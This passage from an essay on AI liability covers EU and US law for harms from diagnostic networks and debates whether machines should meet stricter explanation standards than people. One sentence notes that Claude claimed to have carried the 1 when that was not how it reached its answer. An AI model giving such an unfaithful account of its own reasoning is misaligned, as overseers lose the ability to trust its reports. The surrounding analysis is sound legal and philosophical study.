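The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases in September 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. Claims against hospitals and other users of AI therefore still depend on each country's ordinary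 rules.

Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not support a claim under the product directive either, so the directive would not have helped CK. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use professionally. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

Even a successful claim may not give the patient an explanation. If the court presumes a causal link, she can win without anyone finding out why the network missed the tumour, although disclosure does force the company to show how it tested its product. If the company settles early, there may be no judgment. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, but the public would learn little about cases that end before that stage.

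### The contrast with American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR right. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but no similar federal law entitles patients to the reasons behind a diagnostic network's output.

In the United States, an injured patient would usually sue under state law. Her lawyers could demand extensive evidence from the manufacturer before trial, perhaps more than a European court would order. But in many states she would have to show that a safer design was reasonably available. In the invented case, she might propose training the network on more scans from the newer scanner. If nobody could locate the fault, she might not know what to propose. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

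In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients could not use state law to challenge the safety of a device that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Most authorised AI devices went through quicker procedures, so the ruling protects fewer of their manufacturers.

### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics often demand more transparency from machines than people can provide. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, which other people accept or reject, and nobody asks which of her neurons led to it. Zerilli and colleagues think mach
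decisions should be explained in the same way, and that regulators who insist on details of a machine's internal design may be asking for too much.

People's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when giving their reasons. Claude did something similar when it claimed to have carried the 1. If an unfaithful explanation disqualifies a network from hospital work, it would seem to disqualify many doctors too.

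Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify higher standards for machines, and automated transport is among their examples. The cases in medicine and driving provide further reasons. One network can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a tired radiologist's mistakes affect her own patients. When human reasons are unreliable, people can also draw on long experience of how other people fail. The radiologist's colleagues have a fair idea of what tiredness does, but few would expect her to diagnose pneumonia from a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

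Networks are also easier to examine than radiologists in one respect. An engineer can run the same scan through a network a thousand times with small changes, whereas a radiologist's memory of the scan could affect her later readings. Since manufacturers can produce more evidence, it is not unfair to demand more from them.

The objection works best against line (1) of the argument from opacity, that anyone who answers for a harmful decision must know why the system produced it. A hospital answers for a doctor's mistakes without knowing what happened in the doctor's brain. It can explain how it trained and supervised the doctor. Similarly, a manufacturer can explain how it tested its network.

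The objection that machines are held to a stricter standard than people works less well against European law, which calls for roughly the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, with principles in plain language instead of a formula. European law does treat machines more strictly on liability. If a radiologist misses a tumour without using a network, the patient usually has to prove that the radiologist was careless. If a network misses it, a patient who sues the manufacturer has to prove a defect rather than carelessness, and the court may presume the defect.
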